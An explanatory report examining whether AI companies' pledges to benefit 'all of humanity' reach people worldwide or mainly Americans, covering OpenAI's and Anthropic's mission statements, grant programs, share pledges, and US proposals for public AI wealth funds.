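# National and Global Beneficiaries in Promises That AI Will Benefit Humanity

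## How could AI's gains reach people, and where do borders come in?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, states in *Our structure* that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund, a state fund that would hold shares in AI and other companies and pay the returns to citizens. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the proposal as describing a fund that "provides every citizen" with a stake. The proposal addresses the United States, which has roughly 340 million of the world's more than eight billion people.

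OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. A company's home state is the country where it is incorporated and that does most to tax and regulate it. A plan has national beneficiaries if it limits its payments or services to the citizens or residents of one country, and global beneficiaries if it includes everyone, wherever they live.

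### Four routes out of the company

Suppose a bookkeeper in Nairobi pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $30 to her. She gains $10 of value, which does not appear in anyone's accounts. The company uses the $20 to pay its staff, chip suppliers and electricity bills, and anything left is profit. A government taxes part of that profit, the rest belongs to the owners, and the company or its owners may give some of it away. The gains can therefore reach people as users, as owners, as citizens of a state that collects tax, or as recipients of a gift or a contractual share, and borders affect each of these routes differently.

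Users gain whenever a service is worth more to them than it costs, and if the service is free, they keep all of its value. Companies often have this route in mind when they talk about reaching everyone. OpenAI's *Our principles*, for example, states the goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Legal borders restrict this route fairly little. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found the main American chatbots already available in most countries, though a government can block a foreign service and a company can decline to offer one. Lack of internet access is a harder limit, since even a free chatbot can't reach people who are offline, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) puts their number at two billion.

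Owners gain when a company pays out profits, and long before that when its share price rises because other investors expect profits later. When OpenAI completed its reorganization in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation owned 26%, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors owned the other 47%. Anthropic opened its ownership much wider in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public for the first time. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, a 17% gain for anyone who had bought at the offering price.

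Whether someone could buy shares at $83 depended partly on where they lived. The offering barred sales in any jurisdiction where they would be unlawful before registration under local securities law, so in practice a company has to arrange access country by country. *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report published two weeks before the sale, lists the countries where Anthropic planned to reach individual investors. They are the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan, Australia, Canada and nine countries of the European Economic Area, including Germany, France, Norway and Ireland. All of them are rich, and Kenya is not among them. Investors in these countries weren't guaranteed shares either, because orders were several times the number of shares on offer, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Borders matter less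 once the shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, because a foreigner with savings and a suitable brokerage account can buy them at the market price.

States can be owners too. EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) is about Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests the country's financial reserves. Through a holding like this, part of the growth in an American company's value goes to the state of Singapore. It reaches others only if the state chooses to distribute it.

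Borders matter most when AI's gains are shared through tax. Kenya can tax the bookkeeper's subscription, and some countries also tax what foreign digital firms earn from local customers, but they mostly cannot tax the company's worldwide profit. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI by usage, points out that nearly all frontier model companies are in a handful of rich countries, which gain from the power to set those companies' tax rates. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) observes that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that levies them. The revenue reaches people in other countries only if the government decides to spend it abroad, for instance on foreign aid.

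Donors can give to recipients in other countries, subject to the laws of both countries, but they don't have to. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programs, one on curing diseases and one on limiting AI's risks. If a gift is limited to one country, that limit is set by the rules on who may apply.

Under the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a company would agree now to donate part of its profits later if they ever became a windfall, meaning a noticeable share of world output. Unlike a gift, this contract would bind the company in advance. They suggest a threshold of pre-tax profits equal to about 1% of the world's annual output, which at present would be more than $1 trillion a year for a single firm. The other party to the contract would be a separate body, called the distributor, which would pass the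 money on. Here too, the wording would determine whether borders limit who benefits, because the same clause could name the whole world or one country's unemployed.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that allows them to share their gains with the world but does not require them to send money abroad. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Both companies are incorporated in the US state of Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. That benefit can be a positive effect on one or more "categories of persons, entities, communities or interests". The definition does not specify where the beneficiaries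 must be, and it sets aside no part of the profit for anyone.

### Benefit sharing

When a company sells AI subscriptions in Kenya or shares in Norway, gains spread without anybody setting out to share them. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) separates this passive spread through markets from deliberate schemes. Benefit sharing means deliberately passing on money, access or resources from a technology to people who do not own it. A free chatbot is ordinary commerce if a company offers it to win paying customers, but benefit sharing if it is provided at a loss to rural clinics that will never pay. Tax revenue can also become benefit sharing once a government passes it on.

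Dennis and colleagues, who are concerned with sharing between countries, sort the options by the stage of the business at which something changes hands.

AI's gains can reach people as money once an AI system has earned some. This could mean cash transfers, shares in AI companies, or payments into a global fund for AI development. The advantage of money is that it can go straight to the people who need it most, and they can spend it on things unrelated to AI.

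Access means use of the finished systems. A company might cut its prices in poor countries, open its programming interface (which lets other software use a model) to developers there, or publish a model for anyone to download and run. Access depends on electricity, devices and internet connections, which many intended users lack. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

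Development resources are the computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train models that a country needs to build or adapt its own AI systems. Local developers gain first, and other citizens gain later if the developers make something useful, such as a model that works well in a language the big companies have neglected. Several governments could pool computing power and share it, much as European states pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN. A donor could also pay for cloud computing, which means renting someone else's machines over the internet. That is cheaper to start than building a data center, but the provider can cut off access.

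Borders matter more for development resources than for the other forms, because governments treat advanced chips as a strategic good. Export controls, which are legal limits on what may leave a country, are meant to slow the spread of these chips to rivals. A company that wanted to share computing power with everyone would need its government's permission for some recipients. Sending money usually raises fewer security concerns, but the money has to come from someone's profits or taxes.

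### Why a few home states decide so much

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the profits from its models go to its Californian parent company, Alphabet. Most other leading developers are American or Chinese. There are smaller contenders elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and those countries are wealthy too.

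Counts of what each country produces show the same pattern. In 2025, American organizations produced 59 notable AI models and Chinese organizations produced 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of the field. The United States also hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. Data centers vary in size, so computing power is the better measure. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union.

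This concentration gives the developers' home countries influence over almost every route. The United States sets the tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits and keeps most of the revenue. It writes the securities rules they must follow to sell shares, and the state of Delaware wrote the company law that governs their charters. It can also decide which countries may receive advanced chips. China has comparable powers over its own developers. A government without a frontier company can regulate how people use AI on its territory and tax local sales, but it can't rewrite an American charter or spend American tax revenue.

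A country can have some bargaining power over AI's gains without being home to a frontier AI company. Taiwan does, because one of its companies, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. But most of the world has neither a frontier company nor control over part of the supply chain. For people in those countries, their share of the gains depends largely on decisions made by foreign companies and by governments they did not elect.

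### Should, promised, will

People who write about AI's gains often conflate three questions: who should benefit, who has been promised a benefit, and who will actually benefit. Answering each one requires a different kind of evidence.

Who should benefit from AI is a moral question. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the view that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in making it. They say this is a standard for judging institutions, and they offer no detailed plan for delivering the benefits. By contrast, *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives equations for when a government could afford to share the gains from automation, but states that the equations do not determine who should receive them.

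Mission statements, charters, contracts and bills show who has been promised a benefit from AI. The kind of document matters as well as the wording, since a sentence on a website and a clause in a signed contract can name the same people but give them very different prospects. Who will receive a benefit is a factual question, or a forecast when it concerns the future, and the answer depends on the routes by which AI's gains reach people.

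The people who are promised a gain from AI, those who have a moral claim to one and those who receive one are not always the same. A farmer in a village with no internet connection is part of "all of humanity", so OpenAI's mission covers him, and if Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right he has a moral claim as well. He may still receive nothing, because he uses no chatbot, owns no shares and lives under a government that collects no tax on the profits. A saver in Oslo who got Anthropic shares at the offering price was 17% up by the end of the first day, though nobody had promised her a gain and few people would say that she had a special moral claim to one. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund covers American citizens, but they will get nothing from the fund unless a legislature creates it.

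## Whom do AI companies promise to benefit, and whom do their funds reach?

In every tax return from 2016 to 2024, OpenAI described its purpose as benefiting humanity, but it reworded the rest of its mission statement several times. American nonprofits must summarize their mission on their return each year, and the IRS can use the summary to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording year by year.

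In its 2016 mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole" without needing to earn a financial return, and wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In 2018 it dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In 2021 it no longer said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, and instead said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. In 2024 it removed the goal of even distribution and nearly everything else, leaving one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

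Without the words about distribution, the promise to benefit "all of humanity" is much easier to keep, though it sounds at least as generous as "humanity as a whole". Suppose AI raises incomes by $50,000 a year in San Francisco and by $5 a year in rural Malawi. OpenAI could say that it had fulfilled its 2024 mission because everyone had gained, but the gains would be far from evenly distributed.

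### From a duty to humanity to advice for governments

OpenAI made stronger promises in its 2018 Charter, which says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of their own, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. OpenAI also committed to use any influence it gained over AGI "for the benefit of all", and to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could get in the way. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. These commitments all concern OpenAI's own conduct. The Charter doesn't promise anyone money or give a person in Malawi or Ohio a way to collect anything.

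Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles for the company in April 2026. One is universal prosperity, which he says can be widely shared on two conditions. The first is that the world builds a great deal of AI infrastructure and lowers its cost, which is OpenAI's line of business. The second is that "our governments may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part in the value AI creates. The new document omits the fiduciary duty to humanity. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that it also omits the promise to step aside for a safer rival.

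OpenAI followed this with a plan in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list three goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while working to see that the gains are widely shared, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The third is OpenAI's most explicitly global promise, but it is a promise of a product, and they give no price or date for it. They write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity, which does not guarantee anyone a share. They also want an international organization for AI to reduce catastrophic risk, if necessary by slowing development, but they don't propose that it move money between countries.

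Over eight years, OpenAI's own part in the promise has narrowed toward providing access, while the job of sharing out the wealth has moved toward governments. OpenAI had not withdrawn the older promise as of August 2026, when the Charter was still on its website after both newer documents had appeared. There is a respectable reason for the shift. OpenAI argues in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that decisions about distributing AI's benefits "should not be made by technology companies alone" and belong with democratic institutions and public debate. Many of OpenAI's critics would agree. But democratic institutions are mostly national, and so are the plans put to them, such as OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund.

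### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic put its promise in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. In a second post, Willison (2026) traces the wording through copies that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. The 2021 version commits the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, uses nearly the same words.

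This promise covers how Anthropic will build AI, not whether it will share the proceeds. People outside the United States could still benefit, because if careful development prevented a catastrophe, it would help everyone on Earth. But the promise is hard to check. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

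Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its parent company, Alphabet, is not a public benefit corporation, so this is only a statement of intent. Ortutay recalls that when Google went public in 2004, its prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil," which was also not legally binding.

### Grants

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2026, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). The foundation has begun to spend a small part of that. Earlier that year, its board chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That is less than 1% of the stake's value, although shares are harder to sell before a company goes public. The $1 billion includes the first spending from the foundation's $25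 billion commitment. It covers medical science, the effects of AI on jobs, community programs and what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes preparing for biological threats and testing AI models for safety.

The OpenAI Foundation's community money has gone to Americans. The foundation launched its People-First AI Fund in September 2025 with $50 million. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations across the United States, chosen from nearly 3,000 applicants. The remaining $9.5 million went to a few larger projects, such as Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven. The foundation added another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in October 2026. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) places them in 35 states and Washington, D.C. These grants are unrestricted and average about $300,000, and recipients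 don't have to use OpenAI's products or any other AI.

Medical research is different, because a discovery made in Boston can help a patient in Lagos. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that the foundation is giving more than $125 million to nonprofits and universities to create and preserve scientific datasets, which it wants to make broadly available to researchers. Taylor also promises work on deadly diseases that attract too little funding. The money goes to institutions, and whether patients in poor countries eventually gain will depend on which diseases the researchers choose and what any resulting treatments cost.

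OpenAI and its foundation have also made some grants that explicitly cross borders. The largest is a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Cities anywhere in the world could submit proposals. In August 2026 the company itself offered $1 million in cash, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to 14 policy projects in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. Two of the projects are at Brazilian institutions, one of them a public hospital that will test an AI system for organizing patient records. No institution in Africa or South Asia is on the list. In November OpenAI announced a £1 million gift to the King's Trust, a British charity, to teach AI skills to as many as 25,000 young people in the United Kingdom, or £40 each if it reaches that many.

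Anthropic announced two programs in June 2026. Claude Corps, the better described of the two, is a $150 million fellowship program. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that it will place 1,000 people trained to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with nonprofits around the United States for a year. At least 400 host organizations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Claude. With 400 hosts, the cash grants would total only $4 million, so most of the budget must go to the fellows, the credits and running the program. Anthropic's stated aim, quoted in WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, is to "extend the benefits of AI to communities across America". The program also introduces several hundred organizations to Anthropic's product. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, hopes it will expand after its first year.

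The other program, the $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies that Anthropic considers promising responses to AI's effects on work. The money will therefore go to researchers, and workers who lose their jobs will benefit only if a government acts on the results. Any government can use a good study, so this fund may do more for people in other countries than Claude Corps will, but Anthropic gave few details when it announced the money.

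Bella DeVaan, who studies the giving of the very rich at a progressive research organization, objects to the whole approach. She told Gamboa that companies can't define their own altruistic mandate and that the public has to do it for them, through government. Her argument is a strong criticism of self-regulation, but someone like the bookkeeper in Nairobi would still have no say in the mandate, because a government she can't vote for would define it.

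### Pledges of shares

The grant programs are worth far less than the shares that Anthropic and its founders have pledged. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's stock market debut.

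The fund can grow faster than the company. For every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, the board may choose to add another 2% of the shares. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with 5%, or $50 billion. If the company then reached $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, or $105 billion. The fund would have more than doubled while the company grew by half.

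Anthropic was much less precise about who would get the money. It wrote that it "might explore large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations", but did not identify the populations. Its one example is the labor market, where it warns that AI could cause instability "for many workers", without saying in which countries. Two days later, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic and OpenAI had still not settled who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans.

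The fund's legal form doesn't settle who will benefit either. It will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. An American private foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment, but a company of this kind has no such minimum and has to disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that such a company can also make payments to individuals that a charity could not. So Anthropic could use the fund to send cash directly to poor households abroad or to laid-off Americans, or it could pay out nothing for some years. Mittendorf described the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act.

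Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The company also matches shares that employees pledge. About half of employees take part, and early hires could have each share they gave matched with three from the company. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good under all these commitments combined (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026).

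There is reason to expect some of this wealth to leave the United States. Olson notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, often to health programs in very poor countries. Charities are already preparing for more money. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment to supply many more recipients with the mobile phones they need to receive it. In July, the funder Coefficient Giving, whose founders were early investors in Anthropic, raised its commitment to the global health grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Daniela Amodei has said she expects Anthropic's success to lead to more philanthropy aimed at "ensuring that everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity".

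But donors who have pledged to give can choose any recipient. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings program for children. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to know where most of the money will go.

### The promises and the recipients side by side

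| Document or program | Beneficiary named | What is promised | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter (2018), OpenAI | Humanity | To use OpenAI's influence over AGI for the benefit of all | Everyone in principle, with no means of payment |
| Principles (April 2026), OpenAI | Everyone | Access to AI; "new economic models" left to governments | Users of OpenAI's services |
| June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki | Everyone on Earth | A personal AGI and an opportunity to share in prosperity | Users, once the product exists |
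| Corporate purpose, Anthropic | Humanity, over the long term | Responsible development of advanced AI | Nobody in particular |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 and 2026 | American communities | $100 million in grants | US nonprofits |
| Public Data for Health | Researchers and patients | More than $125 million in grants | Nonprofits and universities; the data is for researchers broadly |
| Rockefeller partnership | City residents | $50 million | Cities worldwide that apply |
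| OpenAI policy grants | Society at large | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects in the US, EU, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea |
| Claude Corps | "Communities across America" | $150 million for fellows, small grants and credits | US nonprofits and early-career workers |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | Workers affected by AI | $200 million for policy research | Researchers |
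| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Nonprofits and "specific populations" | 5% of shares, possibly more | Undecided |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | None | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offering price | Whomever the founders choose |

The widest promises in the table, to humanity or to everyone on Earth, offer technology or good conduct. When the companies and OpenAI's foundation have chosen communities to fund, they have mostly chosen American ones. The People-First AI Fund and Claude Corps together total $250 million, all for the United States. Programs designed to be open to other countries, or aimed at one of them, total a little over $50 million, nearly all of it in the partnership for cities. Medical research fits neither group, since its grants may go to American laboratories and its results may reach anyone.

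Both totals are very small compared with the pledged money that has no destination yet. Anthropic's 5% and its founders' pledges were worth about $187 billion at the valuation of the public offering, roughly 750 times the amount set aside for American communities. AI companies have chosen to keep some early programs in their home country, but they have not yet decided where nearly all of the wealth they have pledged will go.

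Discounts on the technology could be another exception to the pattern. Anthropic offers nonprofits and scientific institutions cheaper access to Claude. Eligibility depends on the type of organization, so the discount can go to a well-funded American laboratory but not to a small business in a poor country.

### The companies' reply: access is the main benefit

The companies would say that a list of grants omits most of what they do for the world. Anthropic writes that most of the work toward its mission happens inside the company, in safety research, biomedical research and discounts. OpenAI claims more broadly that giving people AI to use is the main way to benefit them.

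Altman and Pachocki argue for this by comparing AI with electricity. They describe a rural American town in the 1920s, where people hauled water and washed clothes by hand until the power lines came. Electricity first brought evening light, pumps and refrigeration. Larger gains came over decades, as people with electricity found new uses for it in medicine and industry. Altman and Pachocki conclude that AI should be available to everyone, as much as they need, for whatever they choose. They add that wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few companies or governments. In their view, even OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power serve the mission, because they make AI cheaper and more plentiful.

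ChatGPT's scale gives the argument some force. OpenAI put the number of users at 1 billion in August 2026, far more people than any grant program reaches. If the average user got $10 a year more in value than they paid, the gain would be $10 billion a year, or 100 times what the People-First AI Fund has paid out in its two rounds.

Access does not do everything a share of the profits would. A translator in Manila who loses her clients to ChatGPT has the same free account as everyone else, but it doesn't replace her income. OpenAI also sets the terms of access and can change them. The comparison with electricity helps OpenAI less than it first appears to, because most American farms got power lines only after the federal government began lending money to build them in the 1930s. Private utilities had seen too little profit in connecting the farms.

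When OpenAI announced its 14 policy grants in August, it acknowledged that broad access is "only part of the equation" and that the outcome will also depend on how societies distribute AI's benefits. One grant helps the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, run working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, along with an international group that will study how countries could prepare and coordinate.

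## Why do governments want to keep AI's gains at home?

In 2026, OpenAI, a left-wing senator and President Trump each backed a way to give the public a share of AI's profits. They disagreed about how big the share should be and who should control it, but all three meant the American public.

### OpenAI's fund for every citizen

The proposal for a public wealth fund comes from OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 6, 2026). Gardels reasons that as machines do more of the work, less of the economy's income goes to wages and more to the machines' owners, so people who own nothing fall behind even while the economy grows. A fund that holds shares on their behalf would give them some of the owners' income.

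OpenAI wants policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first assets would come from. The fund would make long-term investments in both AI companies and the much larger set of firms that use AI, which would protect the fund if most of the profit went to, say, insurers that cut costs with AI rather than the companies that built the models. The same paper suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on corporate AI earnings, according to The Decoder.

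OpenAI presented the paper as a way of "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone", but the fund, which is still a proposal, would be for citizens only. The company called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and had received more than 400 responses to them by June 9.

### Sanders's bill for half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much larger version in a bill in June. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax every company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI services, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each company would pay the tax once, by issuing enough new shares to give the government half ownership.

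Suppose a company has 100 million shares. To pay the tax, it would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, so it would need no cash. An investor with one million shares would keep them, but her stake would fall from 1% of the company to 0.5%. If the company later issued 10 million shares to its staff, it would owe the government another 10 million.

A company that combines AI with other business would have to separate the two within 90 days, so that the government received half of only the AI business. Alphabet would presumably have to split Google DeepMind from its search engine, a much bigger intervention than an ordinary tax.

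Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the government's shares and choose company directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Those directors could lawfully put these goals ahead of profit. Sanders seems to care about this control at least as much as the money. He told reporters he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

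Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year. Sanders puts the initial value at $7 trillion, so spending could reach $350 billion in the first year. It is unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would keep its shares, and Sanders expects dividends to cover the spending, though he acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable. Because the fund would own half of the shares, the companies together would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to cover the full 5%.

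The case for the bill rests on what all of humanity contributed to AI. Its findings describe AI as a public resource built on people's books, songs, code and conversations, and conclude that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". But the money would go to "direct payments to the American people" and to health care, education, housing and a healthy environment for people in the United States. If AI companies trained their models on the work of novelists in Lagos and Vermont, both novelists contributed in the same way, but only the one in Vermont would get a payment.

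Congress would decide later exactly who in the United States qualifies. Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises more than $1,000 to "everyone in America". Dividing $350 billion by the country's 340 million residents gives about $1,030, so the estimate appears to include immigrants who are not citizens. OpenAI's wording is narrower on this point. Neither plan would pay a Brazilian nurse living in Brazil. If the nurse lived in Texas, she would probably qualify under Sanders's plan but not under OpenAI's. An American living in Berlin would qualify under OpenAI's plan but might not under Sanders's.

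Foreigners would still help to pay for Sanders's fund. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and a saver in Oslo who owns Anthropic shares would both have their stakes halved, as American shareholders would, but neither would receive a dividend from the American fund. A company usually could not avoid the tax by moving its legal home abroad. It would generally still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, or if its managers still ran a substantial business mainly from the United States. Sanders describes his targets as the largest AI companies in America, but the definition of a taxable company is not limited to American ones.

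As of August, the bill, S. 4825, had one sponsor, and its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call judged that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In September, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that lawmakers have struggled to agree on far less sweeping rules for AI. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

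### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's "partnership"

Altman had been promoting a smaller, voluntary version of public ownership for more than a year. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in early June that he had first pitched it to Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in recent weeks. AI companies would give the government some of their shares, and the returns could fund public purposes, such as a dividend to every American household. According to the Miami Herald, the 2025 pitch already proposed that several AI companies donate equity to start a fund. So the stake and the fund in the April paper seem to be parts of the same plan.

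In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI developers would hand over similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares could go into children's Trump Accounts or another vehicle for American households. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone abroad would receive a payment.

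Trump liked the general idea. On June 5 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He said the American people would benefit from AI's success and that "by doing that, they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

Trump was vaguer by the autumn. In a September 28 interview with TIME, he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) notes in *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* that both Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in that company.

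Trump has therefore not committed to a plan, and the OpenAI talks were still very preliminary when Axios described them. Axios also expects that a deal with AI developers would need an act of Congress. The government acquired its 9.9% of Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and no such law covers AI developers.

### Where the pressure comes from

When AI replaces workers, the losses are concentrated in particular places, while the gains can go anywhere. If a bank in Ohio replaces 500 employees with software, their families lose a wage and the bank's shareholders gain, wherever they live. The families can vote against their representative, who then has a reason to look for money to compensate them. The same thing could happen in Manila, but the Philippine government cannot tax OpenAI's worldwide profits, so it would have much less to give voters who pressed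 it for help.

Fear of job losses can have this effect before many people have lost their jobs. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed the companies' leaders for the popularity of Sanders's proposal. He said Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed the public with predictions of mass unemployment and then begun to retract them when "the damage to public trust is done". Amodei still discussed the possibility in a June essay quoted by Roll Call. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, a significant fraction of workers would probably need long-term income support, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund it.

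The pressure on Trump came partly from his own supporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Steve Bannon, a broadcaster and Trump's former chief strategist, attacked AI companies for months over lost jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists. The White House had rebuffed Republican lawmakers who tried to restrict the industry. A payment to households would let Trump respond to this anger without accepting the regulation he opposes.

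Data centers give local people more direct power. They occupy land and use a great deal of electricity, and the communities around them can object. TIME cited a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building them. NOTUS described this local resistance as a threat to AI's development, because companies cannot train or run their models without the buildings. Trump replied to TIME that data centers lower local taxes and that Loudoun County in Virginia made $1.5 billion from them. He was offering residents a benefit in return for the burden, and a national dividend would extend that bargain to the whole country. A household in Kenya cannot delay a data center in Virginia by objecting at a planning meeting, so nobody needs to offer it a benefit to get the center built.

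Public support for industry gives taxpayers another claim. The government took its share of Intel in return for money it had mostly already promised the company as subsidies, and the White House has called the result a "direct windfall for American taxpayers". By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, though chip stocks in general had done well. The argument, familiar from private investment, is that if the public carries some of the risk, it should get some of the profit. This applies less directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had no comparable grant. But they benefit from American security policy, because export controls make it harder for Chinese rivals to buy the best chips.

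All of these pressures work through elections. Trump and Sanders made their proposals in June, five months before congressional elections. Trump's stated purpose was to make Americans like AI more. Sending half of an AI dividend to poor countries might do more good than spending it all at home, but it would not serve that purpose. Sanders wants to challenge the AI companies, but he faces the same electorate. This helps explain why both men limited the benefits to Americans, even though they disagree about nearly everything else.

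### What the companies might get in return

Some investors doubt that OpenAI's main purpose is to share wealth. They told Axios that the stake looked like a publicity stunt, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it more of a "political move" to win favor with the administration. OpenAI had an obvious reason to please the government when the reports appeared, because the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Altman had said that the review process wasn't quite "optimal".

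Altman first made the pitch in early 2025, long before that review, so the review cannot have been his original reason, but it could explain why the talks became more active. He may also have expected public ownership to reduce hostility to AI, which would benefit OpenAI even if the money also helped the people who received it.

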